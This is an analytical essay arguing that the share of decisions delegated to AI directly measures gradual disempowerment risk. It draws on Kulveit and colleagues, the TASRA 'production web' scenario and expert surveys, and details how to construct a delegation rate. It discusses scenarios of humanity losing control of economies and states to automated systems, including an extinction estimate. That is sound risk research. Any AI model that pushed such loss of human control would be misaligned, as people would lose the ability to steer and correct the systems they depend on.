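# AI adoption and delegation as direct measures of gradual disempowerment risk

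## What gradual disempowerment is and why it is hard to detect

Gradual disempowerment is the possible loss of human influence over society's main systems through many small handovers to AI, without a sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term, and ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted a version of the paper later that year. Most earlier accounts of AI catastrophe involve either a person who uses AI to do harm or an AI system that seizes power for itself. Gradual disempowerment requires neither, because companies, governments and households could each hand work to AI systems that follow instructions faithfully and still leave people with little say over how the economy, the state and culture develop.

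Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, so they cannot neglect people too badly without failing. For example, a government that ruins its population loses tax revenue and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues call this dependence implicit alignment, where "alignment" means the degree to which a system gives people what they want. They suspect that people may underrate it because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI removes this dependence, deliberate steering also weakens, since a strike only hurts an employer who needs the strikers.

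In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. Most of the economy is people making things for other people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to tasks that machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to differ because it may come to do nearly all cognitive work, including the work displaced people would otherwise move to. Wages would then no longer be people's main source of income, and firms would have less reason to make what people want. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because ideas have so far needed people to carry them, and a creed that destroyed its followers tended to die with them. AI systems that write, pass on and select content could keep such a creed going.

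Competition pushes firms to delegate to AI, because a firm whose managers check every decision falls behind one that lets AI systems decide faster. Minimum wages, payroll taxes and safety rules also make employees more expensive, and mostly do not apply to software. People who think AI will soon do a job stop training for it, and employers stop paying for the training, so the supply of skilled workers shrinks before AI can fully replace them.

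### A state that lives on AI profits

A government that raises most of its revenue from wages and from what wage earners buy has a fiscal reason to keep people healthy, educated and employed, and it relies on most of them to pay their taxes without coercion. Suppose that over twenty years AI systems take over most office work. Income tax receipts fall, but taxes on the profits of AI companies fill the gap and fund an allowance for every citizen. The budget balances and nobody goes hungry, but the government now depends on a handful of companies and their data centres for revenue, and citizens depend on the government for income. Closing a university now costs the government little in future revenue, and a general strike is only an inconvenience, but the government has to take it seriously when a large AI company threatens to move abroad.

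The companies can then use their position to win lighter regulation and cheaper electricity. They can also buy newspapers and fund politicians, and so shape what voters think of the arrangement. Voters who live on the allowance may hesitate to back anything that would slow the companies that pay for it. Because the government now provides most people's income, it has leverage over them that it lacked when their taxes funded it. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because redistribution repairs the economic problem by making everyone rely more heavily on the state, just when the state has much less reason to respond to their needs.

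Something similar already exists in what political scientists call "rentier states", whose governments rely more on oil or similar income than on taxing their people. Kulveit and colleagues note that citizens of these states take less part in politics, and that the government can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of a "token tax" on AI use, makes the same comparison and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose their incentive to do so. It overstates the case by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi citizens are generally fairly comfortable but have little say in their government, which is closer to what the thesis predicts.

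The comparison with oil states could overstate the risk or understate it. Norway stayed a democracy after finding oil, though it had been one for a long time and still taxes its people heavily. Oil states also need human soldiers, police and clerks, any of whom can refuse an order. A state that automated those jobs as well would depend less on its population than any oil state has.

Relative disempowerment means that people keep or even increase their wealth while their share of influence over the economy, the state and culture shrinks. Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure their basic needs or freedoms, however rich their society looks. Relative disempowerment could become absolute if, for example, AI operations outbid people for the land, energy and raw materials that both need.

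### Who would lose, and whether people would resist

The critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. It argues that wages may vanish, but people would still own the capital, so the income would still go to people, even if only to a few. The heads of the leading governments and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to strike a deal. The critique considers AI systems with bad goals and small groups of people with too much power to be larger dangers. It guesses that a loss of power by all humans, with technical alignment solved, is about ten times less likely than those.

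Ownership may protect people less than this critique implies. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the critique is right that it matters who loses. Statistics on AI use cannot settle that question, because they can show that a person no longer makes a decision but not whose interests the AI serves in making it.

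Handing decisions to AI is not always a loss. A well-aligned AI system might decide better than a selfish or careless official, and according to the critique, refusing to hand over in such a case could be a grave mistake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) usefully distinguishes delegation from permanent disempowerment. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the goals, the rules and who holds authority. They are permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic way of restoring it.

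In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that the gradual scenarios include feedback that makes disempowerment worse but omit feedback that would slow it, such as organised opposition or people's dislike of having a technology pushed on them. Jedlička expects trends to branch or reverse, perhaps through open conflict. This seems right as a warning against extrapolating today's adoption curves in a straight line. But people have to notice a problem to resist it, and part of the gradual disempowerment thesis is that there would be little to notice.

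### Why no single event marks the loss

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) divides gradual loss of control into a hazard (AI with general capabilities), an event (AI displaces human labour) and a consequence (people lose autonomy). In practice, the event would consist of millions of separate choices about staffing and software over many years, so it would be hard to date.

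Formal authority can also long outlast real influence. Every act of the British Parliament still needs the monarch's assent. No monarch has refused it since 1708, yet nobody can say exactly when refusal stopped being a real option. Ministers could likewise keep signing laws after AI systems had come to propose, draft and interpret them. The usual statistics would not reveal this shift, because GDP might grow quickly, crime fall and public services improve while it happened.

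Each step would have a good local reason. A purchasing manager lets an AI system choose suppliers because it gets better prices, and a ministry lets one sort applications because the queue is too long. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. Such teams keep a person in the job, so employment figures would show little change. But the values in their output could drift from those of people working without AI.

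*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a follow-up essay by one of the paper's co-authors, describes how people reassure themselves by turning to a different system each time one is questioned. When they hear that AI may strip them of economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute wealth. If the state may stop needing them, they answer that culture and democratic institutions will hold it in check. If culture is in doubt, they suggest there may be an economic fix. Each answer is reasonable and could be correct if only one system were in trouble, but they all fail if a falling need for people weakens all three systems together.

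A danger of this form is a structural risk, meaning harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions rather than from a single accident or misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued for viewing AI this way in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. One of their examples is the European railway system of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all. Historians still argue about how much this contributed to the First World War, but the timetables could do damage without any train malfunctioning or anyone misusing the railways. In many such situations, changing one person's behaviour would barely change the risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

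Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that structural harms build up slowly enough to leave, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. It lists gradual loss of control as an example but treats all structural harms as outside its scope. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also finds the slowness reassuring, because people will understand the problem better as it unfolds and will have more capable AI to help with it. This reassurance depends on someone being able to measure the problem as it develops, and so far there is little harm to measure directly. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for AI agents (AI systems that can act, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments), describes the structural risks from such agents as mostly theoretical.

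### Adoption and delegation

Adoption is any use of AI by a person, firm or agency, regardless of how much authority they give it. Delegation is letting an AI system take a decision or action that a person would otherwise take. For example, a landlord who asks an AI system to draft a reply to a tenant, then reads, edits and sends it, has adopted AI. If the landlord connects the system to the inbox and lets it answer tenants on its own, the landlord has delegated to it, because the system now decides what tenants are told and perhaps whether a plumber comes. A survey that asked landlords whether they use AI would not distinguish these cases, since the answer is yes in both.

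Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) draw a similar contrast in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They class drafting an email as reversible, but group sending one outside the organisation with actions that nobody can easily undo, such as making a financial trade or deleting a database. They define delegation as including a transfer of responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and some basis for trust, as well as permission to act. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) uses a narrower definition, the transfer of authority to carry out a task, which is easier to measure because a log can record that the system sent the message. But the landlord may well remain responsible for the message long after they have stopped reading the mail.

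Some cases fall between the two. A landlord who presses "send" on every draft without reading it still takes the final action but no longer makes the decision, and a count of who pressed the button would not show that.

### Late warning or direct measure

A lagging indicator changes only after the event people want to be warned about. Unemployment is the textbook example, because employers tend to lay people off once a downturn is under way. Figures on AI use also look like a lagging indicator to anyone worried about what AI can do. A model gains an ability in the laboratory, companies buy access some time later, and surveys record the purchase later still.

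Gradual disempowerment may need a different interpretation, which can be described in terms from disaster planning. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations reference page, explains risk as the interaction of a hazard with exposure and vulnerability. The hazard is the source of harm, such as a river that floods. Exposure is what lies within its reach, such as the houses on the flood plain. Vulnerability is how much harm the flood would do to them, which depends on how solid the walls are and whether the residents have anywhere else to go. A count of the houses can't be used to predict when the river will rise, but it isn't a lagging indicator, because it measures part of the risk before any flood.

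For AI, the hazard is a technology that lets economies and states function without people. Exposure is the set of decisions and functions that the technology could take over, and vulnerability is how much people would lose if they no longer controlled those functions. Some argue that deployment is itself the hazard, and Kulveit and colleagues want figures such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. The question is whether figures on AI use come too late to serve as a warning of gradual disempowerment, or whether the share of decisions people have handed to AI measures the danger directly, while people can still take those decisions back.

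## The argument that deployment is itself the hazard

People who fear a sudden loss of control to AI have good reason to disregard statistics on its use and rely on laboratory tests of models instead. In their scenario, an AI system becomes able to deceive its developers or copy itself onto outside computers, and acts on that ability soon afterwards, perhaps while the company that trained it is still the only one running it. Sales figures and surveys of users come much later. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In September 2023, the US Census Bureau estimated that 3.7% of American firms used AI of any kind to produce goods or services. Anyone relying on business surveys to learn what GPT-4 could do would have been at least a year behind. In a fast takeoff, where AI goes from ordinary to overwhelming ability within months or even days, such surveys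 might record nothing at all before the event.

The case for using the same statistics to track gradual disempowerment rests on four claims:

1. The harm is that people lose influence over an economy, a state and a culture that all keep working.
2. People lose this influence as AI takes over functions they used to perform. A capable model that nobody deploys displaces nobody.
3. The share of functions that people have delegated is therefore part of the cause of the harm, and not a symptom that appears afterwards.
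4. People can observe this share while they can still reverse the loss.

Kulveit and colleagues make most of this argument, though not in these steps. They expect that people could lose their influence without any single transformative advance in AI. If so, laboratory tests that look for a dangerous leap in ability could keep finding nothing while it happened. Most of the measures they propose therefore concern society rather than the models. These include AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, how much popular content people still make, and how complex legislation has become, as a rough guide to whether people can still follow it. When they wrote in early 2025, people had delegated only a small part of their economic choices to algorithms, in areas such as trading, logistics and product recommendations.

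In disaster planning, the river is the hazard and the houses on its flood plain are the exposure. AI deployment would normally count as exposure, and calling it the hazard stretches the term. The reason for doing so is that delegating to AI probably makes further delegation more likely, whereas building more houses does not make the river rise. For example, a firm that hands its purchasing to AI lets its buyers go, and a few years later it has nobody who could take the work back.

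### Late for one outcome, early for another

Whether an indicator lags depends on the outcome it is used to predict. James Bonsack patented a cigarette-rolling machine in 1881. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, American adults smoked an average of 54 cigarettes a year in 1900 and 4,345 in 1963, when consumption peaked. The death rate from lung cancer among American men rose from 4.9 per 100,000 in 1930 to 75.6 in 1990, around the time it peaked. Cigarette consumption therefore peaked about 80 years after the machine was patented and about 27 years before the male death rate from lung cancer.

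AI adoption can be an early indicator of gradual disempowerment, which concerns what happens to people after years of use. People who call adoption a lagging indicator are usually thinking of AI's abilities. Cigarette consumption figures were decades late as evidence that machines could make cigarettes cheaply, but they were still one of the best forecasts of lung cancer a health ministry could have used.

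The claim that delegation to AI causes a loss of influence is much less secure than the link between smoking and cancer. By the 1950s, researchers could compare smokers with non-smokers and follow both until they died. Nobody can yet compare a country that has delegated half of its important decisions to AI with a similar country that has not, so the claim depends on theory and on imperfect parallels such as the oil states.

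Kulveit and colleagues illustrate one possible order of events with a simplified economic model, inspired by a 2024 paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In the model, AI takes over every task within a fixed period. Wages grow at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Someone who watched only wages would see good news in the early years, while the share of automated tasks was already climbing. The model can't be used to predict dates, but it shows how delegation could be an earlier warning sign than wages.

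### Delegation that gives people more influence

One objection to the claim that people lose influence when they hand over functions is that delegation often helps them. A tenants' association might use an AI agent to file appeals that its members could never have afforded. It would then have more influence over the landlord than before, even though it had delegated a lot of work and probably some decisions. A landlord might use a similar agent to reject repair requests, and a simple count of delegated decisions would treat the two cases alike.

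The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects to many proposed metrics on the grounds that even if everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered in an important sense, and many would be pleased with the help. It suggests combining adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a given sector.

The post also considers a formal definition of power from research on AI agents. Roughly, it defines a person's power as how well they could do, from their current position, on average across a range of possible goals. People would gain power by this measure whenever AI widened the range of things they could achieve. However, the measure assumes that they make the best possible use of their position. In the post's example, an AI system hands someone a remote control for the universe but does not explain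 the buttons. This person would have enormous power by the formal measure but little idea how to use it.

For this reason, the post also proposes checking whether people can predict how a system will behave. An artist who can realise a particular vision has more power in this sense than one who prompts an AI system and picks the best output. A reply to the post compares good tools to a musical instrument. A piano lets a composer create music that the voice alone could not make, while programming sound waves directly can produce any sound but does not empower a composer in the same way. Other suggestions in the post include asking people whether they feel disempowered and testing whether human reviewers catch planted mistakes.

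One answer to the objection is that individuals can gain while people as a whole lose. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional work and reach wider audiences, but their cultures are marginal within the states that surround them. Similarly, each programmer could finish more work than ever while fewer and fewer people understand the software that banks and hospitals depend on.

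This answer only partly defends the argument, because it shows that people could feel empowered while losing influence, but not that they lose influence whenever they delegate. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list the difference between helpful assistance and harmful displacement as an open research question. Until someone can tell the two apart, a rising delegation rate is a reason to look more closely at a sector, but weak evidence of harm by itself.

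### Owners who delegate to managers

Shareholders of large companies delegate almost every decision to managers, but few people would call them disempowered, because they can vote out the board, sue it or sell their shares. Perhaps citizens can likewise keep control of an economy that AI runs.

Large-scale delegation to corporate managers weakened shareholders for decades, although they went on collecting dividends. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means classified 44% of the 200 largest American non-financial companies as controlled by their managers, because no shareholder owned enough to direct them. Shareholders later regained some of this control through hostile takeovers and activist investing.

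Shareholders also had advantages that people may lack with AI. They could compare a manager's results with those of other managers, and replace one with another who had no particular loyalty to the first. Managers worked at a human pace, so auditors could reconstruct what they had done. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could supervise AI labour closely, because the work would be too fast, large in scale and complex. If the human experts have also left the profession, an owner who is unhappy with one AI system can only replace it with another, possibly from the same supplier.

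The comparison with managers does show that the delegation rate leaves out an essential part of control, the ability to take work back from AI. Two companies could each let AI make 80% of their decisions, but one with staff who understand the work and can resume it would be far more in control than one with neither the staff nor the records.

### Capability still comes first

Firms can delegate to AI only the work it can do, and the competitive pressure to delegate grows as AI becomes more capable. Kulveit and colleagues quote MacInnes and colleagues, who wrote in a 2024 study of competition between states that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". If this is right, a test showing that AI can do a job as well as a person is also a forecast that AI will soon be doing it. Delegation figures would then be a lagging measure, confirming the forecast a few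 years later.

Capability gives the earlier signal, but it is a poor guide to how much people will delegate or when. Laws, insurance, cost and dislike can hold back a system that works. This leaves a gap, known as deployment overhang, between the autonomy AI systems could handle and the autonomy people give them. Smoking followed a similar pattern. Men and women in the United States could buy the same machine-made cigarettes, but women took up smoking later, and their lung-cancer deaths also peaked later. Smoking rates revealed this difference, which no one could have inferred from the cigarette-making machine alone.

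A harder problem is that people can lose influence before they delegate anything. Suppose the union of a port's crane operators has always won good terms because a strike would stop the port within a day. The owners buy an automated system, test it successfully and leave it switched off. The operators still move every container, so the delegation rate is zero. But at the next pay negotiation, both sides know that a strike would do much less damage. Kulveit and colleagues say that unions could lose leverage in this way because of "the presence of AI alternatives".

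In this example, workers lose much of their bargaining power to AI that could replace them, even though nobody has deployed it. The danger may lie in that loss of leverage. If so, the share of work delegated to AI is only a rough proxy for it. The proxy looks even rougher for security forces. Soldiers and police are a small part of any country's workforce, so a government could automate their jobs and stop depending on people who might refuse its orders, while the national delegation rate barely changed.

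The exposure argument has a partial reply. A threat to replace people only works if they believe it, and they are more likely to believe it when another port has already run for a year without operators. Deployment in one place therefore weakens workers in others, who could get some warning from the first place's figures. Statisticians could also give more weight to functions, such as policing, that people have historically been able to withhold. Even with these changes, a delegation rate will tend to understate the loss wherever the threat of replacement is enough. It would help to publish the rate next to an estimate of how much work employers could hand over at short notice, which is closer to what disaster planners mean by exposure.

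### Whether the warning comes in time

A leading indicator is of little use if it moves too late for anyone to act. The 27 years between the peaks in cigarette consumption and male lung-cancer deaths left time for research, warning labels and advertising bans. No one knows the equivalent interval for delegation to AI. Kulveit and colleagues list thresholds and tipping points among the questions that still need research, so they don't claim to know how much delegation would leave people unable to recover their influence. There may be no single level, since a country might be able to reclaim its tax office at 90% delegation but not its power grid at 40%.

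Smokers can lower their own risk of cancer by quitting even if everybody else continues, but firms may not have a similar option. If a firm puts people back in charge of its decisions while its rivals do not, it could go out of business, and AI would then make a larger share of the industry's decisions than before. Governments would have to act across an industry, and sometimes across borders, for the warning to do much good.

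The modest version of the argument is easier to defend. Requiring a human decision is easier before an office has dismissed its staff than afterwards, and the delegation rate shows roughly how far offices have gone in replacing staff with AI. That is enough to justify collecting the figures now, even without knowing at what point the change becomes irreversible.

### The production web

The exposure argument is strongest in a scenario from *TASRA* (2023), Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI. Kulveit and colleagues quote the scenario as a match for their own concern. In the scenario, companies automate internally to work faster, then prefer to deal with other automated companies because those deals also close faster. People cannot agree on when or how much to slow this down. Eventually the automated companies form a closed loop, or "production web". Its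 members have "no production- or consumption-driven incentive to protect human well-being", and they eventually become harmful.

A furniture maker could start the process by letting an AI system buy its timber. The system places orders within seconds, so it favours sawmills that can quote a price at once. A sawmill whose sales staff reply the next morning loses the account and installs an AI sales agent. That agent then favours hauliers that confirm immediately. Each AI system does what its owner asked, and none of the firms set out to exclude people. If the same thing happens among mines, power companies and machine builders, a group of firms could supply one another with everything they need. They would no longer depend on human workers, and human customers might make up a shrinking share of their sales.

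The AI systems in this story need not improve after the first few have entered the market. A laboratory could test the furniture maker's purchasing agent every month and correctly report that it was honest, obedient and no more capable than before, even as the number of trades with no person on either side grew. A survey asking firms whether they use AI would not detect this growth either, because they would all have answered yes early on. The useful statistics would be the share of trades between two automated parties, and how far the automated industries could keep running on each other's output.

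In a 2024 essay that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch estimates a 50% chance that, after AI reaches general human-level abilities, humanity will gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to human extinction. Most of that probability falls between 2030 and 2040. The mechanism is again a set of automated industries that can together sustain an economy without people. This is Critch's personal judgement, and others who take the mechanism seriously put the probability far lower.

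The scenario's weak point is consumer demand. If people still own the companies and spend the dividends, some companies have to make what people want to buy, so companies can't trade only with one another. To stop serving people, companies would have to reinvest nearly all their profits in one another, or people would have to stop owning them in practice. Either could happen, but neither follows from fast trading alone. Critch and Russell also believe regulation could prevent the outcome if governments acted early and together.

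### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a different forecast in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and distinguish between inventing a method, using it in products, and the much slower work of changing how organisations operate. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric power because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes can kill people. They also expect a growing share of human work to be directing and checking AI systems.

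Slow diffusion alone would not refute the exposure argument. Gradual disempowerment could still happen over forty years, and a slower process would give delegation statistics more time to be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with part of the argument, since they think the important risks arise when people deploy AI, and that better models do not automatically gain power. They take seriously dangers such as growing inequality, concentrated power and the erosion of democracy.

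The main disagreement is about how competition affects human control. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to punish strict oversight, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly controlled AI to be bad for business because it makes expensive mistakes and attracts regulators. They point to self-driving cars, where the more cautious Waymo outlasted less careful competitors. But self-driving cars favour their case because a crash is public and the victim can sue. If an AI system slowly shifts a company's purchasing away from what its customers would have wanted, there is no incident to investigate, and the company may become more profitable.

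Good delegation figures could help settle this dispute. If AI is a normal technology, the share of decisions made without a person should level off in high-stakes work, because firms find checking worthwhile. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the share should keep rising there too, as firms that check less take business from firms that check more. AI has become much more capable since both works appeared in 2025, but neither forecast assumed that it would stop improving. The evidence that would distinguish them is how much control organisations keep once AI systems are good enough to work without it.

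### How experts rated the loss of human agency

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how specialists rank this danger against others. In three rounds from September to November 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI. The survey used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers.

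One of the 24 risks was loss of human agency and autonomy. The study defines this as people delegating key decisions to AI, and says they might come to feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape their own lives or become mentally weaker from lack of practice. Delegation is therefore part of the risk as the study defines it. The study also defines an organisation's exposure as how far its people, operations and assets interact with AI systems or depend on them. A delegation rate would come close to measuring this exposure.

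The panel rated loss of agency as serious, but not among the worst risks. Experts spread their probabilities over five levels of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Loss of agency was not among the five risks with the highest average severity under current practices, which scored between 3.44 and 3.49, or among the five that panellists most often named as a top concern. When Saeri and colleagues asked what would happen if governments and organisations took practical, cost-effective precautions, the panel gave loss of agency a 5–10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Five other risks stayed above 10%.

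This ranking is weaker evidence against gradual disempowerment than it may seem. A harm counted as catastrophic only if, within five years, it reached a level such as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. A slow loss of influence could be well under way by 2030 without reaching any of these thresholds. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may be easier to imagine for security threats than for gradual social and economic change.

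The survey also divides the subject among several categories. Experts rated concentration of power among the five most severe risks, with an 18% chance of catastrophe under current practices and 11% with precautions. They also gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance with precautions. Kulveit and colleagues would regard both as part of the same process. Someone who feared that AI would leave workers without leverage and a few companies in charge could have expressed that fear under any of the three headings.

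The percentages warrant some caution. Experts rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise (127 experts rated human agency), and people who worry about a risk may be more likely to study it. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than forecasters with a proven record do.

The panellists described the problem differently in their written comments. One put most of the responsibility on users, and wanted them to learn more about AI and think critically when they delegate. This panellist gave a 10% chance of catastrophe under current practices and 5% with precautions, citing gradual disempowerment as a reason not to go lower. Another blamed the developers, who decide before anyone uses a system how much autonomy it leaves to people. A third expected the issue to be badly neglected over the next five years, even though those years might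 be the only real chance to avoid the worst outcomes. This panellist feared that by the time something went wrong, society would depend too heavily on millions of AI agents to switch them off and find the fault.

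## How a delegation rate is built

A delegation rate is the share of a defined set of decisions or actions that AI takes. To calculate one, a statistician has to choose what counts as a single decision, which decisions to include, how much authority the AI has in each, and how much each one matters. The formula is:

D = sum(w_i × a_i) / sum(w_i)

Here a_i is the AI's authority in decision i, from 0 (a person decides) to 1 (the AI decides alone). The weight w_i represents the decision's stakes. If every decision has the same weight, D is the average of the a_i.

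Suppose an office makes 1,000 spending decisions in a year:

| Number of decisions | Value of each | Total value | Who decides | a_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | £100 | £90,000 | AI alone | 1 |
| 90 | £10,000 | £900,000 | AI recommends, a person approves | 0.5 |
| 10 | £1 million | £10 million | People | 0 |

If every decision counts equally, the delegation rate is (900 + 45) / 1,000, or 94.5%. If the office weights decisions by value, the rate is £540,000 / £10.99 million, or 4.9%. If it counts only full automation, approved recommendations score 0 instead of 0.5, and the rates fall to 90% by count and 0.8% by value. All four figures are correct, and a newspaper could use them to report either that AI runs the office or that it hardly matters there.

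### What counts as one decision

Suppose 200 people apply for a job. An AI system rejects 180 of them, and a manager reads the other 20 applications and hires someone. If each hire counts as one decision, a person made the only decision and the delegation rate is zero. If each application counts as one decision, AI made 180 of the 200 decisions and the rate is 90%. The higher figure is closer to what the applicants experienced and reflects the AI system's agenda control, since the manager could only choose from the applicants it had not rejected.

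AI companies' records usually count conversations, but these counts are a poor measure of decisions. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, point out that a task may take several conversations or share one with other tasks. The records also don't show whether the user relied on the answer or was only experimenting. Lee and colleagues instead studied "skill files", the written instructions people use to set up an AI agent for a recurring job, because writing one shows some commitment to handing the job over. They compared about 888,000 files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with the US government's descriptions of nearly 18,000 work tasks, and ranked occupations by how closely the work resembles what people have built agents to do. The ranking isn't a delegation rate, though, because it doesn't account for how often each file is used, which might be thousands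 of times a day or never.

AI can also change how many decisions there are. Suppose a shop manager sets prices once a week and makes 500 other decisions a year. The manager then hands pricing to an AI system that resets prices every hour, or 8,760 times a year. By a simple count, the shop's delegation rate rises from zero to about 95%, although the manager has given up only 52 of 552 decisions. It would be better to count each week's pricing as one decision, however often the software revises it, which would give a rate of about 9%.

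### Which decisions to include

The denominator of a delegation rate should cover every decision AI could have made, including those people kept for themselves. AI companies' records omit most of the decisions people kept, because they only cover people who use the product. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) compared the occupations represented in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI system, with the American workforce. Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 32% of consumer conversations but 3.4% of employment, while food preparation workers accounted for 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of employment.

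Yin and Ogut partly correct for this by reweighting the conversations to match each occupation's share of the workforce. Reweighting doesn't correct for differences within an occupation, since accountants who use Claude may do different work from accountants who don't. More conversations from the same product wouldn't help either, because they would come from the same unrepresentative group. Yin and Ogut also warn that such records are better at showing how AI helps its users than how it replaces workers. This seriously limits their use for studying gradual disempowerment, because a worker who has lost a job to AI no longer appears in the records as someone using it at work.

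Business surveys have better samples, but a question such as "Does your firm use AI?" only measures adoption. A survey could measure delegation by asking firms to list a few common decisions, such as approving refunds or choosing suppliers, and state who made the last hundred of each.

A statistician also has to decide whether older software counts as AI. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the American aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to perform. That definition covers a 1970s autopilot as well as an AI agent. Banks used fixed rules to block suspicious card payments long before language models existed. If those rules count, the delegation rate for card payments has been high for decades. Otherwise, a bank that replaces them with a language model will report a sudden rise in delegation,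 even though its staff have not given up any decisions.

A delegation rate would be more informative if it separated decisions made by people, older software and AI, and showed which of them made each decision before. Gradual disempowerment mainly concerns decisions that people used to make. But replacing fixed rules with AI can also reduce human control, because a person wrote the old rules and an auditor can read them, while a language model's criteria may not exist in any form a person could check.

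### How much authority the AI has

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed the best-known scale of machine authority, which has ten levels, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of underwater robots. In the commonly used version, the person does everything at level 1. At level 2 the computer offers all the options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single recommendation. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within a set time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and tells the person afterwards, always at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

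The levels are in order, but the steps between them aren't equal, so the scale doesn't justify giving level 5 a value of 0.5. Level 6 is especially hard to score because how much control someone gets from an hour to object depends on whether they are at their desk or asleep.

Readers also can't always tell from one number which part of the work a machine does. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. *Algorithms in the court*, a study of how fair people consider automated justice, applies a similar division to judges. At its highest level of automated information gathering, the computer collects, filters and ranks the material without showing it to anyone.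 A judge could still choose the sentence there, so a_i for that choice would be 0 even though the judge had never seen the evidence. Recording a separate a_i for each stage would make this difference visible.

Recent scales for AI agents focus on how people and agents share work. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by what is left for the user to do:

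1. An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over its tasks.
3. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. An approver is involved only when the agent needs permission, for example for a risky step.
5. An observer can only monitor the agent.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. That separation suits a delegation rate, which should measure how much authority people have given AI, not how much it could handle. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same five levels to help companies sort their agents by risk.

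However, the "user" in this scheme can be another AI agent. An agent that needs approval for each risky step would count as level 4 even if a second agent gave the approval. Anyone using the scale to measure delegation would have to check that the approver is human.

The same label can also mean different things on different scales, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) shows. In a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues, AI is a "consultant" if it does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it. In the scale by Feng and colleagues, the user is the consultant, and the agent plans and acts on its own over long periods. A company that reported its systems as "consultant level" could mean either.

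The cut-off can matter as much as the scale. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, had two language models rate 18,796 work tasks by how much of each task an AI agent could do with the technology of October 2026. Tasks that people could at least partly hand over take up an estimated 35.2% of working time worldwide, but tasks an agent could complete from start to finish take up only 2.5%. These are estimates of what people could delegate, and the actual rate may be much lower. Depending on the cut-off, someone could cite the same study to say that AI can do a third of the world's work or almost none of it.

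Many other statistics on AI and jobs measure what labour economists call "exposure", a term that has a different meaning in disaster planning. In one common definition, a task is exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño give the example of a radiologist who writes reports faster with AI but still has to read the images and sign. The task is exposed, but the radiologist hasn't delegated it. Exposure and delegation rank occupations almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93, so the difference matters more for individual decisions than for comparing occupations.

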